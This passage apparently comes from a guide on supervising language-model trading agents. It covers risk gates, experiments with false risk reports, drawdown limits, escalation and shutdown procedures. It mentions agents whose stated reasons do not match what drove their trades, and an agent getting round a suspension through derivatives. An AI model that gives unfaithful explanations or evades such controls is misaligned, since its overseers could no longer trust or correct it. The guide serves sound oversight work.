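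The gate probably determined many of the results. GPT-5.5 with false reports and GLM-5 with true ones both lost 30.6 per cent, with a maximum drawdown of 38.3 per cent and 120 orders cut, although their proposals differed slightly. If two models order the same assets and both exceed the limit, the gate turns their orders into the same trades. An account's return is then a poor measure of whether its agent has responded to feedback, so a supervisor should compare what the agent proposed before and after each report.

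### Two crisis scenes

Risk feedback matters most in a crisis, and Xue tested it by replaying the 2022 fall in technology shares as interest rates rose and the regional-bank crisis that followed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The prompts hid the dates, although the models may still have recognised the price paths. GPT-5.5, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro each traded both crises once with true risk reports, once with false ones and once with none, which gives 24 runs of only 12 decisions each.

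The gate intervened in every run. In the 2022 scene, its changes amounted to more than 85 per cent of intended exposure in 11 of the 12 runs. The exception was Gemini with true reports, at about 57 per cent. Gemini also came closest to the limits with true reports in the bank crisis, so this effect appeared in all three experimental settings.

Better alignment with the limits again did not mean better returns. In the 2022 scene, Gemini lost 5.3 per cent with true reports and 4.5 per cent without them. DeepSeek lost 1.8 per cent with reports and 3.0 per cent without, and GPT-5.5 lost 2.7 per cent in all three conditions. Differences this small over 12 decisions could easily be due to chance.

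As in the 51-share experiment, the models tried to buy closely related shares at the same time, including several banks during the bank crisis. If a report lists only the gate's cut to each order, the agent doesn't learn from it that the orders were parts of one bet. The report could instead list the account's combined exposure to banks and the loss if all the bank shares fell by 20 per cent. TradeArena has not tested whether models respond better to such a report.

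### What a gate costs and saves

Xue measured the effect of the gate mainly with an agent that follows fixed rules, which makes the comparison cleaner than it would be with a language model. Across 120 simulated markets, the gate lowered the average return by 4.5 percentage points and the average maximum drawdown by 1.5. It reduced the agent's return in roughly three-quarters of the markets and its drawdown in four-fifths.

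The tightness of the limit makes a large difference. In a smaller set of simulated markets, the agent earned 24 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 1.8 per cent when no position could exceed 20 per cent of the account. It earned 42 per cent with a 2.5 per cent drawdown under a 35 per cent cap, 46 per cent with a 2.6 per cent drawdown under a 50 per cent cap, and 47 per cent with a 2.9 per cent drawdown with no gate. Compared with no gate, the strictest cap reduced the return by almost half and the maximum drawdown by about one percentage point.

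Those markets exaggerate the cost because the agent's forecasts worked far too well in them, and a limit costs more when it cuts good bets. With a 35 per cent cap, the agent's Sharpe ratio was 7.7 in those markets, compared with 0.5 on actual prices from 2021 to 2026. On the actual prices of the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether, the agent earned 13.6 per cent over five years with the gate and 7.5 per cent without it. Its maximum drawdown was 37 per cent with the gate and 51 per cent without it.

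Results for shorter periods show that nearly all of the benefit came from one of them:

| Period | Return with the gate | Return without | Drawdown with the gate | Drawdown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | -15.9% | -35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The gate raised returns by 19 points in the period with the heaviest losses and lowered them by between 19 and 37 points in each of the others. In the last two periods, the drawdown was slightly larger with the gate than without it, so a limit on positions does not reduce every loss. The periods also overlap, so the table provides less evidence than four separate trials would.

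The simulated market accounts for some of the difference. Without the gate, the agent sent larger orders, and the simulator rejected 221 over the five years, compared with 62 when the gate was in place. An agent whose orders are rejected may be unable to exit a falling position. A smaller account trading the same assets would probably have fewer rejected orders and might gain less from the gate.

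Xue ran two language models both with and without a gate. With the gate, both had slightly smaller drawdowns but lower returns. One lost 30.6 per cent with the gate and 16.6 per cent without it, while the gate reduced its drawdown only from 40 to 38 per cent. These were single runs over one year, but they suggest that a gate with poorly chosen limits can leave an account with nearly the same risk and a worse result.

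One likely reason is that the gate capped individual positions and turnover (the amount traded at each step), but not losses or the combined size of related positions. If the cap was the default 35 per cent, Bitcoin and Ether, which often fall together, could take up 70 per cent of the account. A turnover limit can also slow an agent's exit from a falling market, so an operator should exempt orders that reduce exposure.

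### Missing limits in published agents

Few published trading agents have such a gate. As part of an assessment framework called FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena rated 15 designs on four stages of market stress: spotting danger early, reacting fast, containing losses and recovering afterwards. No design earned full credit on any stage, and 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit".

None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. If the market falls sharply during that time, the agent's order will be based on an old price.

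Seven of the designs have public code, and none of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a cap on positions or a drawdown limit outside the model. (A stop-loss is an order to sell once the price or the account falls to a set level.) In some cases, the paper or the code gives the impression that a limit exists:

- QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.
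- TradingAgents has a stop-loss value, which the model writes into its report and no code acts on.
- FinAgent's code includes a strategy with a stop-loss that the trading program never runs.
- FinMem's risk-averse mode is inactive in the released version.

No credit means only that a paper does not describe a control; a running system may still have it. FinCon's rating may be too harsh, because FinMem earned partial credit for trading less aggressively after losses, and FinCon's warning is meant to achieve something similar. None of the seven releases contains code for sending orders to a broker, so they can't lose real money as published. Whoever connects one to a live account has to build the limits, even if the design includes a "risk manager", which may not enforce any.

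### From a loss budget to a limit

The operator can derive an exposure limit from two figures, the largest loss the owner will accept and the fall in prices that the account must survive:

maximum exposure = tolerable loss / stress move

If the owner of a $1 million account accepts a loss of 5 per cent and the stress move is a 20 per cent fall, the limit is 25 per cent of capital, or $250,000 in shares. A 20 per cent fall would then cost $50,000. The calculation doesn't require a forecast or an estimate of how likely the fall is.

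The stress move has to reflect what the account holds. With the example account's beta of 1.3, a 20 per cent market fall becomes a stress move of 26 per cent, and the limit drops to about 19 per cent of capital.

The stress move should also cover the longest period during which the account might be unable to reduce its position. If the operator might not act until after a repeat of the full 34 per cent fall of March 2020, the limit for ordinary shares drops to about 15 per cent.

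A stop-loss cannot replace this limit, because prices can jump past it. Suppose the account is fully invested with an order to sell after a 5 per cent loss. If the market opens 20 per cent lower, the order sells at the new price and the account loses $200,000.

Concentration needs its own limit. Suppose the owner will accept a 2 per cent loss from a disaster at any one company, and the operator assumes that the company's shares could fall 40 per cent overnight. The limit is then 5 per cent of capital for all of that company's securities together. The 8 per cent cap on each share in the 51-share experiment would have allowed 16 per cent in Alphabet's two share classes, and a 40 per cent fall in both would have cost 6.4 per cent of capital. The same calculation works for a sector, a country or any group of positions that, according to the correlation estimates, move together.

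### When the agent simply holds

A gate that only checks orders can stop an agent from adding to a losing position, but it can't stop the agent from holding that position through a bear market, because holding requires no order. TradeArena avoids part of this problem by having the agent propose a full set of target weights at each step and letting the gate reduce them. With other designs, the operator needs a separate program that checks the account's positions and can send orders to reduce them.

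That program can recalculate the limit from the remaining loss budget. Suppose the account holds the full $250,000 in shares and the market falls 8 per cent. It has lost $20,000 of its $50,000 budget, so the new limit is the remaining $30,000 divided by 0.2, or $150,000. The program sells $80,000 of the remaining $230,000 in shares. If the market then falls another 20 per cent at once, the total loss is exactly $50,000. Without the sale, it would have been $66,000.

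If the market instead returns to its starting level, an account that made the sale ends about $7,000 below where it began, while one that didn't breaks even. Repeated falls and recoveries would gradually use up the budget. Checking the limit less often reduces these losses but leaves the account exposed to larger moves between checks.

Wang and Saxena argue that a hard limit should stop an agent from trading, not sell its position. They simulated a market in which 400 agents copied the selling decisions of a DeepSeek model. A sudden crash lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without the agents and by 17.3 per cent with them. Barring an account from trading once it had lost 3 per cent removed the extra fall, as did freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop. When each account instead sold everything after a 3 per cent loss, the first sales pushed other accounts past the same limit,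 and the price fell by more than half in every run. Making the agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes also deepened the crash, to 35.9 per cent.

The result is a good reason not to give hundreds of accounts the same selling trigger. It is weaker evidence about a long bear market, because the simulation assumes that the asset's true value stays at $100 and includes traders who buy whenever the price is lower. These assumptions make prices recover within the hour and make holding the right decision. A single $1 million account invested in large American companies also has almost no effect on prices, so its operator can sell in steps as the budget shrinks. The operator of a large fleet should stagger the triggers or use lower limits from the start. A halt is still useful during a crash that lasts minutes, if a person then decides what to do with the position.

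### Wrong reports

Risk reports that can improve an agent's behaviour can also make it worse if they contain errors. A report may count the same rejected order twice, omit a position held at another broker or present yesterday's account data as today's. Xue tested an extreme case by giving three models reports that falsely described repeated limit breaches, blocked orders and high trading costs.

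All three ended the year with lower intended exposure than they had with true reports, by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. GPT-5.5 and Claude also lost between 8 and 9 points more money, while Gemini lost slightly less. Xue calls this a failure to judge how much to trust the reports.

The extra losses may have come from the lack of accurate reports rather than from excessive caution. GPT-5.5 lost 31.0 per cent with false alarms and 31.2 per cent with no reports, while Claude lost 25.7 and 26.6 per cent respectively. More caution was also not obviously wrong for accounts that lost about a fifth of their value even with accurate reports. But the prompt also included the account's actual state, and the experiment gives no sign that the models used it to reject the false report.

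A program should write the report directly from the broker's records and timestamp it, so that no language model has to summarise or remember the figures. The gate should also take positions and prices from the broker, never from the agent's text, so that it still applies the right limit if the report is wrong. If the broker's data are missing or old, the gate can block purchases until it receives current data, while still allowing sales that reduce a confirmed position.

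### Too much caution

An agent that responds strongly to warnings may end up holding so little that its forecasts no longer matter. It would break no limits, so a supervisor who counts only breaches would rate it highly. A long memory can add to the problem. TradeArena's prompts summarise risk events from the past 52 decisions, so an order that was cut can influence a weekly agent for a year. FinCon's warning applies for only one day. An operator can give each warning an expiry date and tell the agent which limits it is close to now.

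Automatic halts can also be too sensitive. In the simulated market, the agents' own trades sometimes set off the ten-minute freeze when nothing was wrong. These false halts averaged 0.6 per calm hour with 400 agents based on the DeepSeek model, and 2.4 with agents based on a Gemini model, which bought whenever prices dipped. When Wang and Saxena raised the threshold from three standard deviations of normal price moves to five, false halts fell to 0.2 per calm hour with the DeepSeek agents and 1.5 with the Gemini agents. The looser rule and the loss limit together still kept each crash within 1.5 points of the depth it reached without agents.

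The operator can measure excessive caution in a live account by recording each order before and after the gate and later calculating what the blocked part would have earned. The record should cover both falling and rising markets, because the TradeArena gate appeared only to reduce returns in every period except the one with the crash. If blocked orders would have made money in both, the agent's forecasts may justify looser limits, and the owner can decide whether to accept a larger loss budget. If the agent rarely comes near its limits and holds mostly cash, the feedback or the standing instructions are more likely to be causing the caution. Replaying some of its decisions without the risk report would help show which.

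## Deciding when to call in a person and when to stop a strategy

A risk gate keeps an account within its limits, but someone still has to decide whether the strategy behind the orders should go on trading. An operator who waits for a loss before working out how to decide will be making up the rules under pressure. The alternative is a ladder of four responses, with triggers that the operator writes down before trading starts:

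1. Automatic reduction: software cuts exposure by a set amount without waiting for anyone.
2. Review: a named person examines the strategy within a stated time while it keeps trading.
3. Suspension: the agent may reduce positions but may not open or enlarge any.
4. Shutdown: the strategy loses its authority to trade.

### Example triggers

The triggers below are examples for a $1 million account with 20 per cent volatility and an owner who can bear a 30 per cent loss. They are not an industry standard, and an operator should replace the figures with ones from the agent's own tests.

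| Signal | Automatic reduction | Review | Suspension | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | 10%: cut exposure by a quarter | 15%: within one trading day | 20% | 30% |
| Concentration | One company above 5% of capital: sell the excess | Effective number of bets below 3 for five days | Below 2 | Still below 2 after 20 days of suspension |
| Exposure that rises while prices fall | Exposure above 85% of capital: sell the excess | Exposure up 10 points, market down 5% in 60 days | Exposure up 10 points, market down 10% | Agent gets round the suspension, for example with derivatives |
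| Risk-gate interventions | The gate cuts the order | Twice the rate seen in testing | Four times that rate | An order reaches the broker without passing the gate |
| Disagreement with a regime detector | Alarm: halve exposure | Agent tries to rebuild exposure within ten days | It tries again after the review | Not on this signal alone |
| Behaviour outside anything tested | None | Same day | At once, for example on an order for a new type of asset | The logs don't explain it within five days |

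The example account has 1.2 effective bets, so it would be suspended on its first day. This is the right result, because the owner must then either accept the concentration in writing or have the strategies reworked before any money is at risk.

A raw count of gate interventions means little without a baseline from testing. TradeArena's gate made about 2,000 changes even to a buy-and-hold portfolio. A sudden rise above an agent's normal rate is more informative.

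If the deadline for any review passes without a written decision, the system should suspend the account by default, so that a holiday or a missed message can't leave a failing strategy at full size. Software can cut exposure by itself, but only a person should be able to lift a suspension.

False alarms add up across signals and strategies. If each of the six signals independently triggers a needless review once every two years, one strategy causes three needless reviews a year and a fleet of 20 causes 60. A reviewer who sees that many will soon approve them without looking, so the operator should consider the total when setting the triggers.

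### Choosing a drawdown limit

The drawdown limit is the easiest trigger to calculate. For Brownian motion, a random path with a steady average return and a steady volatility, Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until the first drawdown of size a as

average time = (σ²e^(2μa/σ²) − σ² − 2μa) / 2μ²

where μ is the average return per year and σ is the annual volatility. Suppose a strategy has a volatility of 20 per cent and a Sharpe ratio of 1, so that it earns 20 per cent a year more than government bills. For a drawdown of 30 per cent, the exponent is 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.04, or 3, and the average time is about eight years. If the strategy has broken and its Sharpe ratio is -1, the same formula gives about one year.

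| Drawdown | Sharpe ratio +1 | Sharpe ratio -1 | Sharpe ratio +0.4 | Sharpe ratio -0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 30% | 8.0 years | 1.0 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 40% | 24.8 years | 1.5 years | 7.4 years | 2.5 years |

A deeper limit distinguishes sound strategies from broken ones much better, because the average time to reach it grows exponentially with the limit for a sound strategy but only in rough proportion to it for a broken one. It works poorly for mediocre strategies. The example account has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, so a 20 per cent limit would stop it about every 16 months even if nothing were wrong.

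A drawdown limit is equivalent to the cumulative-sum test. For a fall in the Sharpe ratio from +1 to -1 at this volatility, the test's score is the drawdown divided by ten percentage points. The threshold of 2.6 that gave one false alarm in five years therefore corresponds to a drawdown of 26 per cent, with the same average delay of ten months. A more sophisticated rule that uses only the account's returns can therefore do little better.

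The right limit depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose the $1 million strategy works for ten years, earning $200,000 a year more than Treasury bills would, and then stops working and loses money at the same rate. Each false stop keeps the account out of the market for three months while people investigate, which costs $50,000 in missed profit.

| Limit | False stops in ten sound years | Share of stops that catch a broken strategy | Loss before the real stop | Missed profit from false stops | Total cost |
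|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 18% | $114,000 | $228,000 | $342,000 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 45% | $205,000 | $62,000 | $267,000 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 71% | $302,000 | $20,000 | $322,000 |

The 30 per cent limit costs the least of the limits compared here, but more than half of the stops it causes are mistakes. If every stop were permanent, the first mistake would cost years of profit. The ladder therefore puts a review and a suspension before shutdown.

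An owner who can't bear a 30 per cent loss should reduce exposure as well as tighten the limit. The formula depends on the ratio of drawdown to volatility, and 30 per cent is 1.5 times the annual volatility. If the owner will accept only a 20 per cent loss, cutting exposure by a third lowers volatility from 20 to about 13 per cent. The 20 per cent limit is then also 1.5 times volatility, so it separates sound from broken strategies as well as the 30 per cent limit did.

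### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that daily returns are normally distributed and independent, that someone watches the account continuously, and that positions keep the same dollar size, so gains and losses do not compound. With compounding, the times for a 30 per cent drawdown become about 13 years and 1.2 years. Less frequent checks lengthen them further because they miss some of the lows. The times are also averages measured from a new high, so a sound strategy can reach the limit within months if it is unlucky.

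Real returns do not follow a normal distribution closely, so a drawdown limit based on one can stop a sound strategy too often. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulated strategies with the same volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 but differently shaped returns. With normally distributed returns, a strategy had a one-in-ten chance over three years of a drawdown deeper than 1.88 times its annual volatility, or about 38 per cent for an account with 20 per cent volatility. For strategies with frequent small gains and rare large losses, such as selling insurance against a crash, that threshold was 2.48 times annual volatility, or about 50 per cent. A 30 per cent limit would have to rise to roughly 40 per cent for these strategies to keep a similar rate of false stops. Their typical drawdown was shallower than with normally distributed returns, so a record of small drawdowns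 does not reveal the risk of a large one.

For crash-insurance strategies, the published figures show that such differences are larger at high Sharpe ratios, although Landolfi writes that they are widest at low ones. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, these strategies' one-in-ten drawdown is 18 per cent deeper than the normal one, and at a Sharpe ratio of 2 it is 73 per cent deeper. An operator should therefore be especially wary of a drawdown limit based on a high Sharpe ratio. The settings are stylised, not estimated from actual funds, and the work is a single-author preprint.

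Trend-following strategies had the reverse problem, with drawdowns of nearly normal depth that lasted 8 to 10 per cent longer in bad cases. Two other departures matter whatever the strategy's style:

- An operator never knows the true Sharpe ratio. An estimate of 1 from three years of data has a standard error of about 0.7, and allowing for that uncertainty deepened the one-in-ten drawdown by 23 per cent.
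- If gains and losses tend to persist for long periods, daily volatility understates the risk over years. With mild persistence of this kind (a Hurst exponent of 0.6, where 0.5 means none), the one-in-ten drawdown doubled. Persistence is hard to measure from three years of returns, so Landolfi recommends treating it as a stress test.

The age of the strategy also matters, because the longer a strategy runs, the more likely it is to suffer a large drawdown by chance. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 20 per cent volatility has a one-in-ten chance of a drawdown of at least 26 per cent within one year, 34 per cent within two and 43 per cent within five. A fixed limit of 30 per cent is therefore loose for a new strategy and tight for an old one. But the owner can't bear a larger loss just because the strategy is older, so the operator can raise the drawdown that triggers a review over time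 and keep the shutdown limit fixed.

Time spent below the previous high is another possible trigger. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how long and how deep a drawdown a manager should expect to find when checking a strategy after ten years. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, there is a 5 per cent chance that the current drawdown has lasted longer than 2.1 years, and a 5 per cent chance that it is deeper than 1.5 times annual volatility. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5 per cent chance that it has lasted seven years or more.

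Those probabilities apply to a single check on a fixed date. An operator who checks a sound strategy every day for ten years has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing the 1.5 limit broken at least once. Calling such a breach a "5 per cent event" in a risk report would greatly exaggerate the evidence against the strategy.

Impatience during the recovery leads to the same mistake. According to a summary by CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's "triple penance" rule is that recovering from the maximum drawdown takes three times as long as falling into it, whatever the Sharpe ratio. The rule describes a chosen bad case under standard assumptions. In the worst one case in 20, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 20 per cent volatility would be down about $135,000 after eight months and need another two years to return to its starting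 value.

### When a stop-loss raises returns

A stop-loss for a whole strategy moves its money into safe assets after a given loss and moves it back after some sign of recovery. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, worked out when such a rule raises the average return. That depends on whether past losses help predict future returns.

If each period's return is independent of the last, past losses don't help predict future returns. A stop-loss then gives up the strategy's return above Treasury bills whenever it keeps the account out of the market. The $1 million example account earns 8 percentage points a year more than bills, so a stop-loss that kept it out a fifth of the time would cost 1.6 points, or $16,000, a year.

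If returns tend to continue in the same direction, the rule can pay. As an approximation, it pays when the correlation between one period's return and the next exceeds the Sharpe ratio for a period of that length. The example account's Sharpe ratio of 0.4 a year is about 0.12 a month, so its monthly returns would need a correlation of at least 0.12. If returns tend to reverse, the rule sells just before the recovery and costs more than it would with independent returns.

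When the market alternates between a good and a bad regime, the rule pays if its time out of the market falls often enough in the bad one. The share required is

(good-regime return − bill rate) / (good-regime return − bad-regime return)

If a strategy earns 12 per cent a year in the good regime and loses 12 per cent in the bad one, while bills pay 4 per cent, stopping it lowers the average return unless at least a third of the time out of the market falls in the bad regime. If the strategy still earns more than bills in the bad regime, stopping it lowers the average return however accurately the regime is identified. In Ang and Bekaert's estimates, world shares earned slightly more than the risk-free rate even in the bear regime. Taken at face value, that imprecise estimate means a stop-loss on world shares could reduce risk but not raise the average return.

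Kaminski and Lo also tested the rule on futures prices from 1993 to 2011, with the rule switching between American shares and ten-year government bonds. Rules that reacted within days mostly lowered returns. Rules based on a month or more of data could raise returns and reduce volatility, and one version improved the Sharpe ratio by as much as a fifth. But the test covered many combinations of settings in a single market, and in those years bonds tended to rise when shares fell, which they did not do in 2022.

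Later work mostly supports stop-losses for reducing risk rather than raising returns. In a thesis on American shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules earned less on average than the benchmark portfolio but reduced losses, especially in falling markets. Varma, in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains*, describes how an investor can sell after a 10 per cent fall, miss the recovery, buy back, and sell again after a further 11 per cent fall. The two sales lock in a loss of about 20 per cent, which can be more than the investor would have lost by holding. The asset manager Research Affiliates nevertheless applies stop-losses to both individual positions and entire quantitative strategies.

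### Dismissing managers by drawdown

Investors have long faced the same decision about human fund managers. Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020), in *Drawdowns*, argue that drawdown rules are particularly useful for detecting managers who have lost the ability to outperform, whether because the market has changed, competitors have copied the strategy or the fund has grown too large. Because drawdown resets to zero at each new high, it shows a decline that old gains can hide for years in a strategy selector's total return.

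Dismissing a manager who is still good is a Type I error, and keeping one who has lost their edge is a Type II error. A tighter limit produces more Type I errors and fewer Type II errors. A rule suited to managers whose skill often fades will be wrong for those whose skill lasts, so the right limit depends on how often strategies stop working. Operators of new trading agents have little history from which to estimate this.

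LeCompte's *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* summarises simulations by Van Hemert and colleagues. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 10 per cent volatility had a 43 per cent chance of a 20 per cent drawdown within ten years if its returns were normal and independent. The chance rose to 55 per cent with the irregular returns and clustered volatility of American shares since 1926. A correlation of 0.1 between one month's return and the next increased the risk of drawdown about as much as a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. Van Hemert and colleagues favour drawdown limits that deepen with time, although LeCompte warns that investors may find it hard to accept ever larger losses.

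One rule in the paper halves the allocation at the drawdown limit and restores it once the strategy has recovered half of the drawdown. Suppose a $1 million account halves its exposure at $850,000. Reaching $925,000 then requires a 17.6 per cent gain on the remaining positions, which would have brought a fully invested account back to $1 million. The rule therefore costs $75,000 if the strategy recovers without falling further, but it halves any further loss. Unless the investor uses the freed risk elsewhere, the rule usually lowers the overall expected return.

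Investors probably dismiss too many good managers. In *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, Bailey and López de Prado estimate that firms dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intend, because the firms assume that returns are independent and normally distributed. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, Harvey and Liu (2020) found that existing tests of skill often fail to detect managers who outperform. Their method lets the investor set an acceptable ratio of missed managers to false discoveries. An operator could use the same method for trading agents.

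Drawdowns carry some information about skill. Yan and Riley (2022), in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows*, found that funds with deep drawdowns tended to have them again. Among funds with good past returns, those with relatively small drawdowns later earned 2.4 per cent a year more than their market risk would explain. A drawdown therefore seems a reasonable trigger for a review, but on this evidence it is a weak reason to shut down a strategy automatically, unless the owner can't afford to lose more.

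### Bad luck, a broken strategy or a changed market

A reviewer has to decide whether a loss comes from bad luck, a broken strategy or a change in the market. If it is bad luck, the operator should keep the strategy running. If the strategy is broken, because its edge has gone or never existed, the operator should shut it down. If the market has changed, the strategy may work again later, and smaller positions or a pause may be enough. Rej and colleagues point out that a drawdown test can't distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio, so the reviewer needs other evidence.

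The reviewer first uses the account's beta to subtract the part of the loss that the market explains. If a loss remains, the reviewer can compare the account with a simple version of the same strategy, such as a plain momentum rule. Losses in both suggest that market conditions no longer suit that style, while a loss in the agent's account alone suggests that the cause is the agent or bad luck.

Completed forecasts usually show whether an agent is still working sooner than profits do. Suppose an agent was right 55 per cent of the time in testing and has been right in 200 of its last 400 forecasts. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an agent whose accuracy was still 55 per cent would do this badly in only about one in 40 samples of that size. Those 400 forecasts might cover three months, and a reviewer could learn almost nothing from profits alone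 over that period. Forecasts for similar shares on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, so the reviewer should treat them as a smaller number of independent forecasts.

The speed of a drawdown helps to identify a change in volatility. Rej and colleagues calculate that, at a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, a drawdown of 0.95 times annual volatility (19 per cent for the account in the table) is very unlikely to take less than about two months. If it happens in two weeks, the cause is probably higher volatility, positions larger than the records suggested, or a software fault, rather than ordinary bad luck.

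Often the evidence won't settle whether to stop a strategy, and the reviewer should say so. A sensible decision is then to cut the position, set a date for another review, and write down what result would lead to shutdown. Without that date and criterion, the strategy can stay under review through an entire bear market.

The agent's own explanation should carry little weight. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any trade, and that reason may be unrelated to what caused the decision. When DX Research Group repeated a situation, some models changed their choices. Those models could have given reasons for both buying and selling based on the same facts.

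A reviewer can test an agent's explanation for a trade by removing the fact it relies on. If the explanation for a purchase is that the company's earnings rose, the reviewer runs the same decision 30 times with the earnings figures and 30 times without them. If the agent buys 27 times with the figures and 26 times without them, the figures had little effect on the decision.

### An agent that buys through a 12 per cent fall

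Suppose an agent manages a $1 million account with $600,000 in shares of large American companies and the rest in cash. The market falls 12 per cent over eight weeks, by about 0.3 per cent a day, and its volatility stays normal. The agent buys another $100,000 of shares when the market is down 4 per cent and again when it is down 8 per cent. It then tries to buy a third time at 12 per cent.

At that point the account is worth $915,000, a drawdown of 8.5 per cent. That is still below the first loss trigger, and a volatility detector would probably not have raised an alarm. But exposure has risen from 60 to 78 per cent of capital. The second purchase set off a review, and the account was suspended once the market had fallen 10 per cent, so the third purchase never reaches the broker.

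The reviewer first confirms the positions with the broker and finds that market exposure explains the whole loss. Nothing suggests that the agent chose bad shares or that the market has entered a new regime. But the agent never went above 70 per cent exposure in path tests. The agent's stated reason is that shares have become cheap relative to profits. The reviewer reruns the decision 30 times without data on profits, and the agent still buys 26 times. Without its memory of earlier price falls, it buys only eight times. The agent is probably buying because its memory is full of price falls that soon reversed.

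The reviewer still doesn't know where the market will go next, so the choice depends on what each outcome would do to the account.

| Decision | Account after a further 20% fall | Account if the market recovers fully |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the third purchase | $752,000 | $1,026,000 |
| Keep exposure at 78% | $772,000 | $1,013,000 |
| Return to 60% | $805,000 | $990,000 |
| Cut to 39% | $844,000 | $964,000 |

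Returning to 60 per cent is defensible because it restores the exposure the owner agreed to and keeps the loss just under 20 per cent in the bad case. The suspension should stay in place until the operator has corrected the memory and the agent has passed the path tests again. Shutdown would be premature, because the review found a fault in how the agent sizes positions but no sign that its forecasts have failed.

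Buying during a fall can be ordinary rebalancing. If the owner had asked the agent to keep 60 per cent of the account in shares, the 12 per cent fall would have reduced them to 57 per cent, and the agent would have needed to buy about $29,000 more. Such purchases wouldn't trigger a review because they never take exposure above 60 per cent. A rule that flagged every purchase in a falling market would flag them unnecessarily.

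### Whether a person should be able to override the system

People often intervene at the wrong time. Kaminski and Lo describe investors who sell near the low and buy near the high, and cite research on American retirement accounts that found savers moved out of shares after extreme losses. They also identify two habits that would affect anyone supervising an agent. Someone facing mounting losses may take more risk to win the money back, and someone who has just lost money on a strategy may wait too long to return to it. Yan and Riley similarly found that investors put less money into funds with deeper drawdowns.

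Supervisors also intervene to take more risk, as Jake Nesler did when he overrode his cautious Claude-based agent. His 30 days of results are too few to tell whether the overrides were wise.

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and leave a system alone because it looks competent. An agent that writes clear reports and has made money for a year gives its supervisor little reason to check each decision. In the DXAP fleet, one agent was still citing a strategy three weeks after it was deleted, and the record doesn't show that its owner noticed. Mondaq's opinion article *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that the most advanced agents are already too fast and complex for a person to follow. It recommends software that monitors the agents and reports to people in terms they can act on.

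Even so, a fully automatic rule can respond only to situations that its designers described. Suppose a company that makes up a tenth of the account splits each share into ten, and the data supplier fails to adjust the price. The holding appears to lose 90 per cent of its value, and the account 9 per cent. The rule may start selling, while a person would recognise the error after one call to the broker. A person can also make judgements that the rule can't. For example, they might learn that a large rival is being forced to sell, as may have happened in August 2007, and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the losses are likely to reverse.

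There is little direct evidence on whether a person who overrides a rule-based trading system improves its results. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared hedge funds run by human judgement with funds run by rules. The comparison can't show whether overrides help, because the two groups of funds differ in many other ways.

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that practitioners still mostly want a person involved when real money is at stake. Jay Azhang of Nof1 said that handing money to a language model and letting it run was "not a thing yet". Doug Clinton, whose firm Intelligent Alpha runs a fund driven by language models, compared managing the models to managing human analysts and said that results can improve when someone tells a model it is showing a bias. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports a similar view among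 human traders. They cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, though they also have jobs to protect.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. The newsletter article *Agents of Change, Indeed* quotes her as suggesting that regulators look at market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty models.

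These views are compatible if people and software have different powers. Software should make urgent cuts in exposure, because it acts within seconds, while a person may delay in the hope of a rebound. A person should decide whether to shut a strategy down or return it to full size, because a day's delay in those decisions does little harm. Anyone on duty should be able to reduce exposure at once, but raising a limit or cancelling an automatic cut should require a second person who has no stake in the strategy's success.

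The operator should record each override, with the reason, the expected result and a date for checking it, and calculate what the account would have earned without the override. It takes time to show that overrides help, because a person deciding by coin toss would get at least seven out of ten right about one time in six.

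## Stopping and restarting a strategy

Shutting down a strategy ends its authority to trade, but the account is still at risk because it holds whatever the agent bought, and orders the agent sent earlier may still be waiting at the broker. The operator should deal with the orders before the positions, because the orders can still fill and change the positions while people are deciding what to do.

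### The shutdown procedure

1. Block new orders. The risk gate should reject everything the agent sends and accept only orders that a named person enters.
2. Cancel open orders. Stop-loss orders need a separate check, because cancelling one removes protection. But if a person sells the shares and leaves the stop-loss in place, it could later sell shares that the account no longer owns.
3. Confirm positions, cash and borrowing with the broker.
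4. Choose between holding, hedging and selling.
5. Record the state. Save the agent's instructions, memory, model version, recent inputs and proposed orders, along with the gate's log, before anyone edits or restarts the software.
6. Inform those responsible. Tell the owner, the risk manager and the broker what has stopped, what the account holds, who is deciding what to do with it, and when they will hear more.

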